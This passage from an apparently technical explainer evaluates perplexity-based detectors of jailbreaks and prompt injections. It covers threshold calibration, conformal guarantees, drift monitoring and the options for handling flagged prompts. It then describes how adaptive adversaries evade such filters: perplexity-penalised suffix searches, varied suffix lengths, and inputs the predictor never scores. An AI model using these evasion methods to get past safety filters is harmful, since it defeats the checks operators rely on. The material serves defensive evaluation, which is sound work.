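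Pratap and colleagues conclude that no other threshold would help, because the jailbreaks score no higher than benign prompts. Their data don't establish this, since they report no scores for benign prompts. But their conclusion agrees with the 23 misses out of 23 in the earlier test and with the Gemini results for readable instructions.

The success rates also show how much they can vary by chance. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24% of the jailbreaks without any defence and 11% with the perplexity filter, while Google's Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5%. If the filter never flagged a prompt, it caused neither change. Many of the differences the paper reports for other defences are no larger than these.

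### A threshold that did not carry over

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares GPT-2 perplexity with detectors that use a model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text. The paper's detector, also called SALLIE, takes the vector at the last token and finds the most similar vectors among labelled examples. Its score is the share of those neighbours that are attacks, averaged over several layers of the model. Unlike perplexity, it needs thousands of known attacks for training.

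Azov and colleagues set the threshold of every detector in the table below in the same way. On one set of texts, they required a false positive rate of at most 0.1% and then minimised the share of attacks missed. They applied the thresholds to texts from other sources, with these results:

| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 99% | 67% | 33% |
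| EEG-Defender | 82% | 62% | 77% |
| PIShield | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| HiddenDetect | 17% | 70% | 2% |
| SALLIE with Gemma 3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| SALLIE with Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |

The perplexity filter flagged 33% of the benign texts in the final test, more than 300 times the limit. The benign texts used to set the threshold were almost all multiple-choice exam questions, but those in the final test were 200 yes-or-no questions with passages, 200 general instructions and 200 hotel reviews. The prompt injections came from the same three sources, and the filter flagged 33% of them too, so it was no more likely to flag an injection than a benign text. Each source supplied a third of the benign texts, so the filter may have flagged one kind of text, whether or not it contained an attack.

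The hidden-state detectors also had this problem. PIShield flagged every benign text, and only SALLIE with Phi-3.5 came close to the 0.1% limit. Azov and colleagues got their best results by asking GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial language model, whether each text was an attack. It missed 7% of the jailbreaks and 1% of the injections and flagged almost none of the benign texts.

### Choosing the threshold

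The failed transfer suggests that an operator should set the threshold using the kind of inputs the detector will screen. The operator collects scores for benign prompts from the deployment, decides what share of them to flag, and sets the threshold at the corresponding quantile. To flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, the operator sets the threshold at the 100th highest score.

The false positive rate on new prompts will differ from 1% because the threshold depends on which benign prompts were sampled. With the threshold at the $k$-th highest of $n$ scores, the rate averages $k/(n+1)$, and for small rates its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{k}/n$. Here the standard deviation is 0.1 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. An operator who wants a rate of 0.1% but has only 999 benign scores has to use the highest score as the threshold. The rate then has a 5%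 chance of exceeding 0.3%.

Using raw traffic in place of benign prompts can set the threshold too high. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 logged prompts are suffix attacks and the operator wants to flag 0.1%. The attacks would probably have the ten highest scores, so the threshold would fall at the lowest-scoring attack instead of at the top of the benign range. A new attack that scored slightly lower would then pass. Someone should therefore read the highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks before setting the threshold.

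**Separate thresholds.** One threshold for all prompts can flag some users' prompts much more often than others'. Suppose 90% of the prompts are English prose, and the other 10% are in other languages or contain code and tend to have higher prediction errors. A threshold that flags 1% overall might flag 0.1% of the English prose and 9.1% of the rest. A prompt in the smaller group would then be 91 times as likely to be flagged.

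The operator can instead sort prompts by language and content type and set a threshold for each group. Each group then has the same false positive rate. The threshold for English prose can be lower, which catches more attacks there. However, every group needs enough benign examples. At a 1% false positive rate, a group with 200 examples has only two scores above the threshold. The software also has to recognise the group correctly, which is hard for an English question that contains a block of code. Small groups may have to share a threshold until the operator has more data. Grouping by length helps for the same reason that token count helped Alon and Kamfonas.

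**Conformal calibration.** This method turns a score into a statement about how rare it is among benign inputs, with a guarantee that holds for any predictor and any sample size. Let $s$ be the score of a new prompt and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the scores of $n$ benign prompts set aside for calibration. The detector computes

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration scores at least as high as the new one. It flags the prompt if $p$ is at most $\alpha$, the false positive rate that the operator will accept. With 999 calibration scores, four of which are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A detector with $\alpha=0.01$ would flag the prompt.

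A benign prompt is guaranteed to have at most an $\alpha$ chance of being flagged. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so its chance of being among the top ten is at most 10/1,000. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the predictor is. Random scores would also satisfy it, but they would catch only 1% of the attacks.

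The argument requires the prompts to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the new prompt in among the calibration prompts must not change their joint probability. Attacks break this assumption because they are not drawn at random from benign traffic. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed attacks. An attacker who can add prompts to the calibration set can also raise the threshold.

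In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) apply conformal calibration to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Several networks learn to reconstruct the next state from the current one, and the detector raises an alarm only if every network's error exceeds a threshold set on normal runs. Prashant and colleagues claim that this guarantees a true positive rate, the share of unusual events detected. But calibration on normal runs can only limit false alarms. The detector will still miss unusual events that the networks happen to reconstruct well.

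Their calibration data also consist of successive steps from a run, each of which depends on the one before. Prompts from the same conversation or the same user have this problem too. Calibrating on only one prompt per user makes exchangeability more plausible.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all benign prompts. Unless the operator calibrates each group separately, a detector could wrongly flag 0.1% of English prose prompts and 9.1% of the rest and still meet the guarantee.

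### Noticing that the traffic has changed

A threshold becomes outdated when users change what they send. The clearest sign is a change in the number of alarms. At 100,000 prompts a day and a false positive rate of 1%, an operator should expect about 1,000 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 31 if prompts are independent. Real counts vary more, because one person may send many similar prompts, but a lasting rise to 1,300 would still mean something had changed.

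The alarm count depends only on the highest scores, so it can stay the same when the other scores change. Conformal $p$-values make such changes easier to see. When the traffic matches the calibration set, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 0, the predictor's errors on typical prompts have grown.

If they bunch near 1, prompts have become easier to predict. The threshold is then higher than it needs to be, and the detector misses attacks that a lower one would catch. This drift is easy to overlook because nobody complains about too few alarms. Comparing the median score of each language and content type from week to week shows which group's scores have changed.

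A new product, a wave of attacks or a software fault can all raise the scores, and an operator can't tell which from the scores alone. To rule out a fault, the operator can keep a few hundred fixed prompts and score them every day. If their scores change, the cause is in the software, such as a new tokeniser or a template added to every prompt. If they stay the same, the traffic has changed, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged prompts to find out how.

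Recalculating the threshold automatically from recent traffic saves work, but it can hide an attack that builds up slowly, because each day's attacks are included in the data used to set the next day's threshold. It is safer to recalibrate on prompts that someone has checked, and then confirm that the detector still catches a stored set of known attacks.

### What to do with a flagged prompt

An operator can refuse a flagged prompt, send it to a second check, rewrite it or merely log it. These responses differ most in what they do to a harmless user:

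| Response | Effect on a harmless prompt | Effect on an attack | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no answer | Stops it | None |
| Second check | Usually only a delay | Stops it if the second check agrees | One more model call per alarm |
| Rewrite | May change what the user asked | Often breaks an unreadable suffix | One more model call before the target starts |
| Log | None | Lets it through | Storage and review |

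In the opening example, refusing every flagged prompt would stop 900 attacks but also turn away 9,990 harmless prompts. Refusing prompts makes sense only when the false positive rate is very low or the user loses little from a mistaken refusal. For instance, a system that summarises a mailbox can leave out a flagged email and tell the user, instead of refusing the whole request.

Suppose that a slower and better classifier then checks the 10,890 flagged prompts, and that it also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless prompts. It flags 810 attacks and about 100 harmless prompts, so 89% of the final alarms are real, but it misses another 90 attacks. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake code for attacks, far more false alarms will remain. The operator should therefore test the second detector on prompts that the first has flagged, not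 on a random sample.

A classifier trained for a related task may wrongly flag many ordinary inputs. Google DeepMind tried ShieldGemma, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, as a detector of prompt injections. It flagged 82% of benign emails in the tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31% in those with Pro. The benign emails were spam, which the researchers think resembles the unsafe content ShieldGemma was trained on. Asking Gemini whether the retrieved text contained an injection worked better. Pro caught at least 98.7% of the attacks made by each method and flagged 2% of the benign emails. Flash flagged no benign emails but caught only 65% to 88% of the attacks.

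Screening by perplexity first saves a lot of computing. If the second check takes half a second per prompt, as Llama Guard did in the gating experiment, checking all 1,000,000 prompts takes 139 hours of processing, while checking only the flagged ones takes 1.5 hours. But as with that gate, most attacks in ordinary language would skip the second check.

Another classifier in the Gemini tests sees only the user's request and the action the model is about to take, not the suspicious text. If the user asked for a summary and the model is about to send an email, the classifier raises an alarm. On Gemini 2.0, none of the three attack methods, including the readable ones, succeeded against it more than 0.4% of the time. It can fail if the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for, such as forwarding emails to a different address. The tests did not measure how often it blocks legitimate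 actions.

**Rewriting.** Another language model can paraphrase the prompt before the target model sees it. The idea is that the paraphrase keeps the meaning but loses the exact tokens on which a suffix depends. On Gemini 1.5 it worked well against two of the three methods. The figures are the attacks' success rates:

| Attack method | Flash, no defence | Flash, paraphrased | Pro, no defence | Pro, paraphrased |
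|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Actor Critic | 97.6% | 1% | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP | 82.4% | 40% | 87.8% | 36.4% |

The researchers paraphrased every email in this test. An operator who paraphrased only the emails flagged by perplexity would get almost none of the benefit against Actor Critic, because the filter flagged none of its instructions. Paraphrasing every email protected Gemini 2.0 less well, and the attacks succeeded 17.6%, 53.0% and 77.4% of the time, in the order of the table.

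Rewriting a prompt can't remove an attack that lies in its meaning. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that rewrites each prompt in seven ways and takes a majority vote over the results. Their jailbreaks had an average success rate of 16.0% with the defence and 13.3% without it. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested paraphrasing on only 20 prompts per model. It lowered the success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%. They call these results provisional because their method of judging success has known defects. They also tested a "perplexity filter" that stopped nothing, but it counts special characters and signs of encoding instead of computing perplexity, so it isn't evidence about prediction error.

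Paraphrasing did not lower the quality of Gemini's summaries of benign emails, but the researchers expect some loss for complicated or detailed prompts. The loss would probably be greatest for code and mathematics, where a small change of wording can change the result. Perplexity is also especially likely to flag these prompts by mistake. Paraphrasing a prompt also delays the answer, because the target model can't start until the paraphrase is ready. A second check can run while the target model is working, and the operator can discard the answer if the check fails.

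Logging a flag without acting on it stops no attack, but harmless users lose only some privacy. It is a sensible way to introduce a new detector, because operators can see from a few weeks of logs how many prompts it flags, in which languages and of what kinds, before they use it to block any.

Logs also make it possible to combine evidence from several prompts. If the false positive rate is 1% and flags are independent, a harmless user has about a one in 700,000 chance of having five or more of 20 prompts flagged. In reality, flags are not independent. Someone who writes in a language that the predictor predicts poorly may have every message flagged, and would look exactly like a persistent attacker. Calibrating by language reduces this problem, but a person should still read the prompts before suspending an account.

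## Testing the detector against an adversary who knows the predictor

Most attacks in the earlier tests were not designed to evade the detector. An adaptive adversary searches for inputs that have the intended effect and score below the detector's threshold. The detector's robustness to such an adversary depends on what the adversary knows and how much searching it can do.

### What the adversary knows and can afford

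An adversary who knows the scoring rule, the predictor and the threshold can compute any input's score before sending it and tell whether it will pass. Security researchers call this white-box access. Partial knowledge is called gray-box access. For example, an adversary who knows only that the detector uses the highest perplexity over ten tokens has to compute scores with a substitute predictor and aim well below the likely threshold.

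In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) consider white-box robustness too strict a requirement for many uses. Companies often keep their models' parameters secret, and adversaries who have the parameters can retrain the model to stop refusing, so they don't need an attack prompt. This argument doesn't cover prompt injection. If a company uses an open model to read customers' emails, an attacker can study the same model's parameters but can't retrain the company's copy.

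Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers usually limit how far the adversary may change an image, so that a person wouldn't notice. Jain and colleagues see little point in such a limit for prompts, because nobody checks them by eye. They limit the adversary's computing instead. In their tests the adversary could run a model 513,000 times, and they estimate that such searches take 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computing as attacks on image classifiers.

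An adversary's search budget affects whether they find an evading input, not whether one exists. Showing whether one exists takes a different kind of evidence, because a failed search can't rule such inputs out. Even with a proof that they exist, the adversary would not know where to look.

### Do evading inputs exist?

**Counting the strings that pass.** Take all strings of $T$ tokens. The predictor's probabilities for them add up to 1. A string with a mean surprisal of at most $\tau$ has a probability of at least $e^{-\tau T}$, so if there are $N$ such strings,

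$$N\,e^{-\tau T}\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad N\le e^{\tau T}$$

This is an upper limit on the number of strings that pass. We can estimate the actual number from text that the predictor itself would generate. Mudireddy and colleagues proved that the mean surprisal of such text approaches its average entropy, called the entropy rate $h$, as the text gets longer. Most of the predictor's probability then belongs to strings that each have probability about $e^{-hT}$. These probabilities add up to nearly 1, so there are roughly $e^{hT}$ such strings. If $h$ is below the threshold $\tau$, most of them pass.

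With $h=3$ nats and $T=20$ tokens, there are about $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$, strings. This estimate is rough because the mean surprisal of 20 tokens varies considerably, but no plausible correction would make the number small.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of this length. A threshold of 4 nats passes at most $e^{80}$ of them, fewer than one in $10^{59}$. The filter rejects almost all strings but still leaves far more than anyone could try. An operator can't solve this by lowering the threshold below $h$, because the filter would then reject most ordinary text too. A two-sided test, which also rejects unusually low scores, doesn't help either, because typical strings have ordinary scores.

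This count leaves open whether any of the passing strings does what the adversary wants.

**Ordinary texts that have the effect.** Suppose that a share $f$ of ordinary texts has the effect the adversary wants. Let $p$ be the distribution of ordinary texts, $A$ the set of texts with the effect, and $q$ the distribution one gets by drawing ordinary texts and keeping only those in $A$. For every text in $A$, $q(x)=p(x)/f$. The divergence of these texts from ordinary ones is therefore

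$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{x\in A}q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\ln\frac{1}{f}$$

If one ordinary text in a million has the effect, the divergence totals 13.8 nats, however long the text is. For a 200-token text, that is 0.07 nats per token. Even a perfect model of the texts that have the effect would predict them only that much better, on average, than a perfect model of ordinary text does.

A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low score, because the effective texts could all be among the strangest that people write. Suppose that individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 nats, as in earlier examples. If the effective texts were the strangest millionth of 200-token texts, they would all score at least 1 nat above the average, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, about 0.5 nats above the average, would catch them all. But if a text's effect is unrelated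 to its predictability, the effective texts score like any others, and the same threshold catches only 1% of them. Pratap and colleagues found that none of the jailbreaks they tested set off a perplexity filter, which suggests that effective texts needn't be strange.

The same quantity $f$ shows how hard it can be to find an effective text, even when such texts exist. The last column below gives the average time to find one by drawing ordinary texts at random and testing 1,000 per second.

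| Share of ordinary texts with the effect | Total divergence | Divergence per token, 200 tokens | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $10^6$ | 13.8 nats | 0.07 nats | 17 minutes |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 27.6 nats | 0.14 nats | 32 years |
| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 46.1 nats | 0.23 nats | 3 billion years |

The divergence per token stays small in every row, but the search goes from trivial to infeasible. Nobody knows $f$ for a real target model. Training the target to refuse more reliably lowers $f$, but adding a perplexity filter doesn't change it. Directed searches are also far more efficient than random drawing, so only experiments can show how hard evasion is.

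### An early search that struggled

In an early experiment of this kind in 2023, Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on five open chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, using each target model as its own predictor. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so the filter could flag these requests only when a suffix was added. For windowed perplexity, they split each prompt into ten-token windows and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in the AdvBench requests.

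The attacks were 20-token suffixes generated with the search method that Zou and colleagues had published that year. Without a filter, they succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna, 70% on Falcon and 96% on Guanaco, but only 4% on ChatGLM and 12% on MPT. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% on ChatGLM and none on the other models, and the windowed filter stopped all of them.

Jain and colleagues then gave the adversary full knowledge of the filter and added a penalty for perplexity. The search now minimised

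$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{perplexity}}$$

where $L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the target model is likely to comply, $L_{\text{perplexity}}$ is low when the text is easy to predict, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 on 100 requests.

The search could not achieve both aims at once. As $\alpha$ rose, attacks succeeded less often, and eventually less often than requests with no suffix. The largest weight at which the suffixes still helped was 0.1. At that weight, nearly all of them passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

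Suffix length also mattered. Jain and colleagues report these averages with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and a ten-token window. The last column is the product of the two rates, which assumes that passing the filter and working on the target are independent. The product is probably too high, because the suffixes that are easiest to predict are likely to be less effective.

| Suffix length | Attack succeeded | Passed the windowed filter | Both, if independent |
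|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% | 9% |

Changing the length alone may therefore have tripled the share of attacks that got past the detector and worked. Testing only at 20 tokens would not have shown this.

The filter also raised false alarms on ordinary instructions from a collection called AlpacaEval. The whole-prompt version flagged an average of 6.3% of them and the windowed version 8.9%, which the paper rounds to one in ten. The rates differed widely between models, with the windowed filter flagging 2.5% of the instructions on ChatGLM and 16.2% on Guanaco. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the threshold was set using short requests written in a similar style, while ordinary instructions vary more. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the windowed filter caught every one, only about 1% of its alarms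 would be real. A more lenient threshold would raise fewer false alarms but let more of the adapted suffixes through, and the paper doesn't measure how many more.

Jain and colleagues called the filter "heavy-handed" but were hopeful about the method, because this simple filter had weakened an attack by an adversary who knew everything about it. In image research, such an adversary usually defeats the detector with little effort. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to the difficulty of searching over text, where an adversary must swap whole tokens rather than slightly adjust pixels. They warned that this difficulty "may rapidly change in the future," but said it also may not.

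A stronger search over tokens, adapted to such filters, later overturned this optimism.

### What adaptation costs the attack

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) say in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that the low success rates in the 2023 experiment had created "a false sense of security". Their predictor is a simple table that counts how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of text. The filter computes perplexity over every run of eight tokens and flags a prompt if any run's perplexity exceeds 38,276. They chose this very lenient threshold so that 99.9% of normal text would pass.

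Boreiko and colleagues tested five attack methods with 300 harmful requests on ten open models, from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. Two of the methods search directly for tokens, and the other three try to produce fluent text. At first, the filter reduced the success of the two token searches to practically zero. The researchers then adapted every method to the filter. Averaged over the ten models, the strongest search succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 89% without the filter. The other token search's success rate fell from 28% to 24%. The fluent methods' success rates hardly changed, but they had been low from the start, at 10% to 22%.

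The filter blocked the strongest search almost completely when the attack was not adapted to it, but lowered attack success by only seven points when the attack was adapted. Testing only unadapted attacks would have overstated how well the filter works against an adversary who knows the predictor.

Results for individual models differed from the average. Adaptation lowered the strongest search's success from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. A stricter threshold also helped. In a test with 50 requests on Llama 2, the strongest search had trouble exceeding 25% success when the filter flagged 5% of normal text instead of 0.1%. However, few public chatbots could refuse one ordinary prompt in 20.

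Even the lenient threshold treated languages very unequally. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests and recorded how many the filter rejected:

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
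| French | 37.7% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | | |

The paper describes this as generalising well on average, but an operator with French or Polish customers would probably disagree. The zeros for Korean and Chinese aren't reassuring either, because the table comes from officially English-only data, and a filter that never flags anything in a language may be insensitive to it.

Boreiko and colleagues also measured how much computation the adapted search needed on Llama 2, in a test with 50 requests. The last column converts their figures to time on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second.

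| Filter | Attack succeeded | Median operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $3.42\times10^{16}$ | 6 minutes |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | $5.17\times10^{16}$ | 9 minutes |
| Windowed perplexity from Llama 2 itself | 62% | $2.34\times10^{17}$ | 39 minutes |

With a far better predictor, the attack needed about four and a half times as much computation as it did with the table of counts, but it succeeded no less often. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that using the target as its own predictor mainly hides the weakness. An evaluation that limits computation may stop the search before it succeeds, making the filter look robust. This may partly explain the 2023 results. The extra computation may still deter an attacker who wants thousands of different prompts, since each takes 39 minutes to find, but not one who needs only a single prompt that works.

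Adapting an attack to evade the detector is harder when the attack can't achieve its aim without raising the detector's score. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, studied robots whose world model generates a short video of the near future, which other software uses to make decisions. The adversary makes small changes to the camera image to spoil that video. The world model generates frames by removing noise, and the detector measures how much the model would still change the finished frames. The model would tend to change spoiled frames more.

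Chen and colleagues let the adversary balance doing damage against evading the detector. They measured damage by how far the generated future was from the one the model would have produced without the attack.

| Weight on evasion | Damage | AUROC of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

The paper's conclusion that the defence holds seems too generous. The attack had lost 77% of its effect at the highest weight, but the adversary had already reduced the detector to chance somewhere between weights of 0.5 and 2, where the attack still did 56% to 86% of its original damage. At weights of 2 and above, attacked videos scored lower than clean ones, so the adversary had sacrificed damage for evasion it didn't need. A two-sided test might have caught the attacks at the highest weight, although an adversary who knew about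 it could aim for an ordinary score. The experiment also covered only four tasks.

Still, the damage fell as evasion improved, because spoiling the video means making it unlike the futures the model has learned, and that is close to what the detector measures. This link is missing in text, where a target model can comply with a request whether or not the wording was hard to predict.

### Inputs the predictor never predicts

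An adversary can bypass the detector by attacking through an input that the detector never scores. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, a world model that plans a simulated robot's movements. The planner receives the current camera image and an image of the goal, then looks for actions that lead from one to the other. A monitor compares the model's prediction of the next camera image with the actual one and treats a large difference as a warning.

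Bhosikar and colleagues changed the goal image by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel. In a block-pushing task, this lowered the planner's success rate from 87% to 32% over 300 episodes. Random noise of twice that size had no effect. The monitor couldn't raise an alarm because the model predicts only future camera images, not the goal image.

The monitor worked much better on images that it did predict. When the researchers altered a single camera frame, it caught every case at a 5% false positive rate. When they altered all the frames consistently, it caught only about half, with AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.91. With every frame altered, each one followed from the altered frames before it, so the prediction error stayed smaller, as it did for slowly drifting sensors.

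A text filter can't check words that reach the target model without passing through the predictor. Retrieved documents, the output of other programs and writing in uploaded pictures can all bypass the predictor. An operator who uses GPT-2 as the predictor and scores only the first 1,024 tokens also leaves the rest of the input unchecked. Lowering the threshold doesn't help with text that is never scored, so an operator should list every route into the target model before studying the score.

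### What a proof about image classifiers implies

The experiments above concern particular detectors. Tramèr (2021) proved a more general result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A classifier with a detector in front of it is robust up to a distance $\varepsilon$ if the detector accepts every normal input and, when an adversary changes a normal input by at most $\varepsilon$, either the detector rejects the result or the classifier still labels it correctly. One can use such a pair to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$.

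Given an input $y$, the new classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $y$, picks any that the detector accepts, and returns the old classifier's label for it. Suppose $y$ is a normal input $x$ that an adversary has changed by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Then $x$ is among the candidates, so the detector accepts at least one. Any accepted candidate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $y$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so its label is correct by assumption.

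Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because it has to search too many candidates. Tramèr offers the result as a check on published claims. Classifiers that resist such changes are hard to build, so a claim about a detector is suspect if it implies an extremely robust classifier. Of the 14 published detectors he checked, 12 had claims that implied classifiers far more robust than any that researchers had built.

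The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of tokens replaced. Suppose someone claims that no replacement of 20 tokens in a prompt can both pass a filter and make the target model handle the request wrongly. If the claim is true, Tramèr's construction gives a slow system that handles every such prompt correctly after any replacement of 10 tokens, without rejecting any. For a 100-token prompt, this system might have to examine about $10^{60}$ candidates.

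The result doesn't apply to an adversary who can rewrite the whole prompt. The proof assumes that the correct label stays the same within the permitted distance $\varepsilon$, but replacing every token can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, so no limit $\varepsilon$ is useful in the theorem. The check is also less informative for text than for images, because researchers have spent less time establishing how robust text systems can be.

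The result also doesn't rule out a filter that only makes attacks harder to find. Tramèr's definition of robustness covers every input within the given distance, whether or not anyone could find it. A filter that stops every attack that can be found with a stated amount of effort can fail that definition and still be useful.

### Secrecy, several predictors and combined checks

An operator can keep the predictor and the threshold private. The adversary must then work with a substitute predictor and leave a margin for error, which makes it harder to find an input that evades the detector. Jain and colleagues point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to secret parameters, and they expect most attacks on commercial chatbots to happen under similar conditions.

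A secret threshold probably won't stay secret for long. An adversary learns something about where it lies from every visible refusal, so an operator should assume that anyone who can send many prompts will estimate it. A private predictor is harder to reconstruct, although public models can approximate its scores. Keeping the target model secret also gives limited protection. Boreiko and colleagues adapted prompts to filters of varying strictness, then tried them on other models, including OpenAI's GPT models, and success rates remained high on most of them.

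Keeping the predictor secret also doesn't help against the ordinary texts in the second derivation, because someone can write a fluent prompt by hand without knowing which predictor will score it.

Another defence is to score each prompt with two or more predictors and flag it if any score is too high. This can expose an input that exploits a quirk of one predictor. Boreiko and colleagues found that perplexities from their table and from Llama 2 rose and fell together on ordinary text, and that the table's values were generally higher. But their comparison excluded prompts adapted to the table alone. A prompt adapted to one predictor may well have an unusual score under another.

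An adversary who knows all the predictors can search for an input that they all score as ordinary, so the protection gained by adding predictors depends on how hard such an input is to find. Adding predictors never stops an attack written as ordinary text, because every good predictor of ordinary text gives it an ordinary score. More predictors can also raise more false alarms.

A second check helps more if it measures something other than prediction error. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks to find instructions hidden in code that a programming assistant reads. One looks for suspicious patterns, one averages the highest surprisals in each comment, name or piece of quoted text, and one measures how much the model's output changes after the software neutralises that item. The F1 score averaged 0.80 over six kinds of attack.

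One test compared CodeSentinel with DePA, which uses the perplexity of each line of code. Attacks aimed at DePA lowered its F1 score from 0.50 to 0.23, while CodeSentinel's fell only from 0.81 to 0.72. Relying on line perplexity alone was clearly a weakness, but the test favored CodeSentinel because the attacks targeted DePA.

Cheng and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at CodeSentinel, which lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. They label this score AUROC in the caption of the results table but F1 in the text. AUROC seems more likely, since they report an AUROC of 0.82 elsewhere. If so, 0.62 is not far above chance. They don't report how often the adapted attacks still worked on the programming assistant. If adaptation also weakened the attacks, the detector is doing better than these scores suggest.

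Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing every prompt reduced the success rate of suffix attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%, so they suggest paraphrasing only prompts that a detector has flagged. This makes sense for attacks that ignore the detector, but an adaptive adversary aims for a score below the threshold. A prompt that gets such a score is never paraphrased, so the adversary has to defeat only the detector.

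The same weakness affects any lightweight filter that decides which prompts a better classifier will see. Alshaalan and Rodrigues, who used their change-point detector this way, warn that adversaries may design suffixes that keep its score low, but their main experiments don't include such an attack. An operator worried about adaptive adversaries should run the better classifier on every prompt, or at least on a random sample of those the filter doesn't flag.

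Multiplying the error rates of two checks can give a false impression of safety. If each check misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but an adversary who knows both checks will look for attacks in that 1%. The second check only makes the search longer. If one candidate in 100 passes both, the adversary needs to try about 100 candidates instead of 10, which may or may not exceed their budget.

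### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

These questions apply to any paper or product that claims to detect attacks by prediction error.

1. **Did anyone attack this detector in particular?** Results for a fixed collection of old attacks don't answer this. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found none of 12 published defences robust to strong attacks designed with the defence in mind.

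2. **What did the adversary know?** The description should cover the scoring rule, the predictor and the threshold separately. If the claim depends on keeping one of them secret, it should say what happens when that secret gets out.

3. **How large was the search budget, and was success still rising when it ran out?** A single success rate can't answer the second half of this question. A curve of success against computing can, and a curve that is still climbing at the end says little about what a richer adversary could do.

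4. **Does the search work when the detector is off?** If it rarely succeeds even then, as on ChatGLM and MPT in the 2023 experiment, its failure against the detector isn't evidence of robustness.

5. **How many inputs both passed the detector and had the intended effect?** A pass rate alone counts harmless failures as evasions. A success rate measured without the detector counts attacks that it would have stopped.

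6. **Could the adversary change the form of the attack?** The test should allow different lengths, positions and styles, including ordinary prose written by people.

7. **What did the same threshold do to harmless prompts?** Robustness measured at one threshold and false alarms measured at another don't belong in the same claim. The harmless prompts should include code and every language that users write in. They should also include innocent prompts that look malicious, since *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) names false alarms on such prompts as one of the two main ways in which detectors fail, alongside missed adaptive attacks.

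8. **Does the predictor score everything that the target model reads?** If it doesn't, the claim covers only the part that it scores.

9. **Would the claim imply something implausible?** If it covers every possible change up to a certain size, Tramèr's construction shows how robust a classifier it implies. If it covers only the attacks that someone tried, the claim should say so.

10. **Has anyone repeated the test recently?** Both searches and target models change. The 2023 experiment reported its results honestly, and two years later a stronger search succeeded against the same kind of filter 62% of the time.
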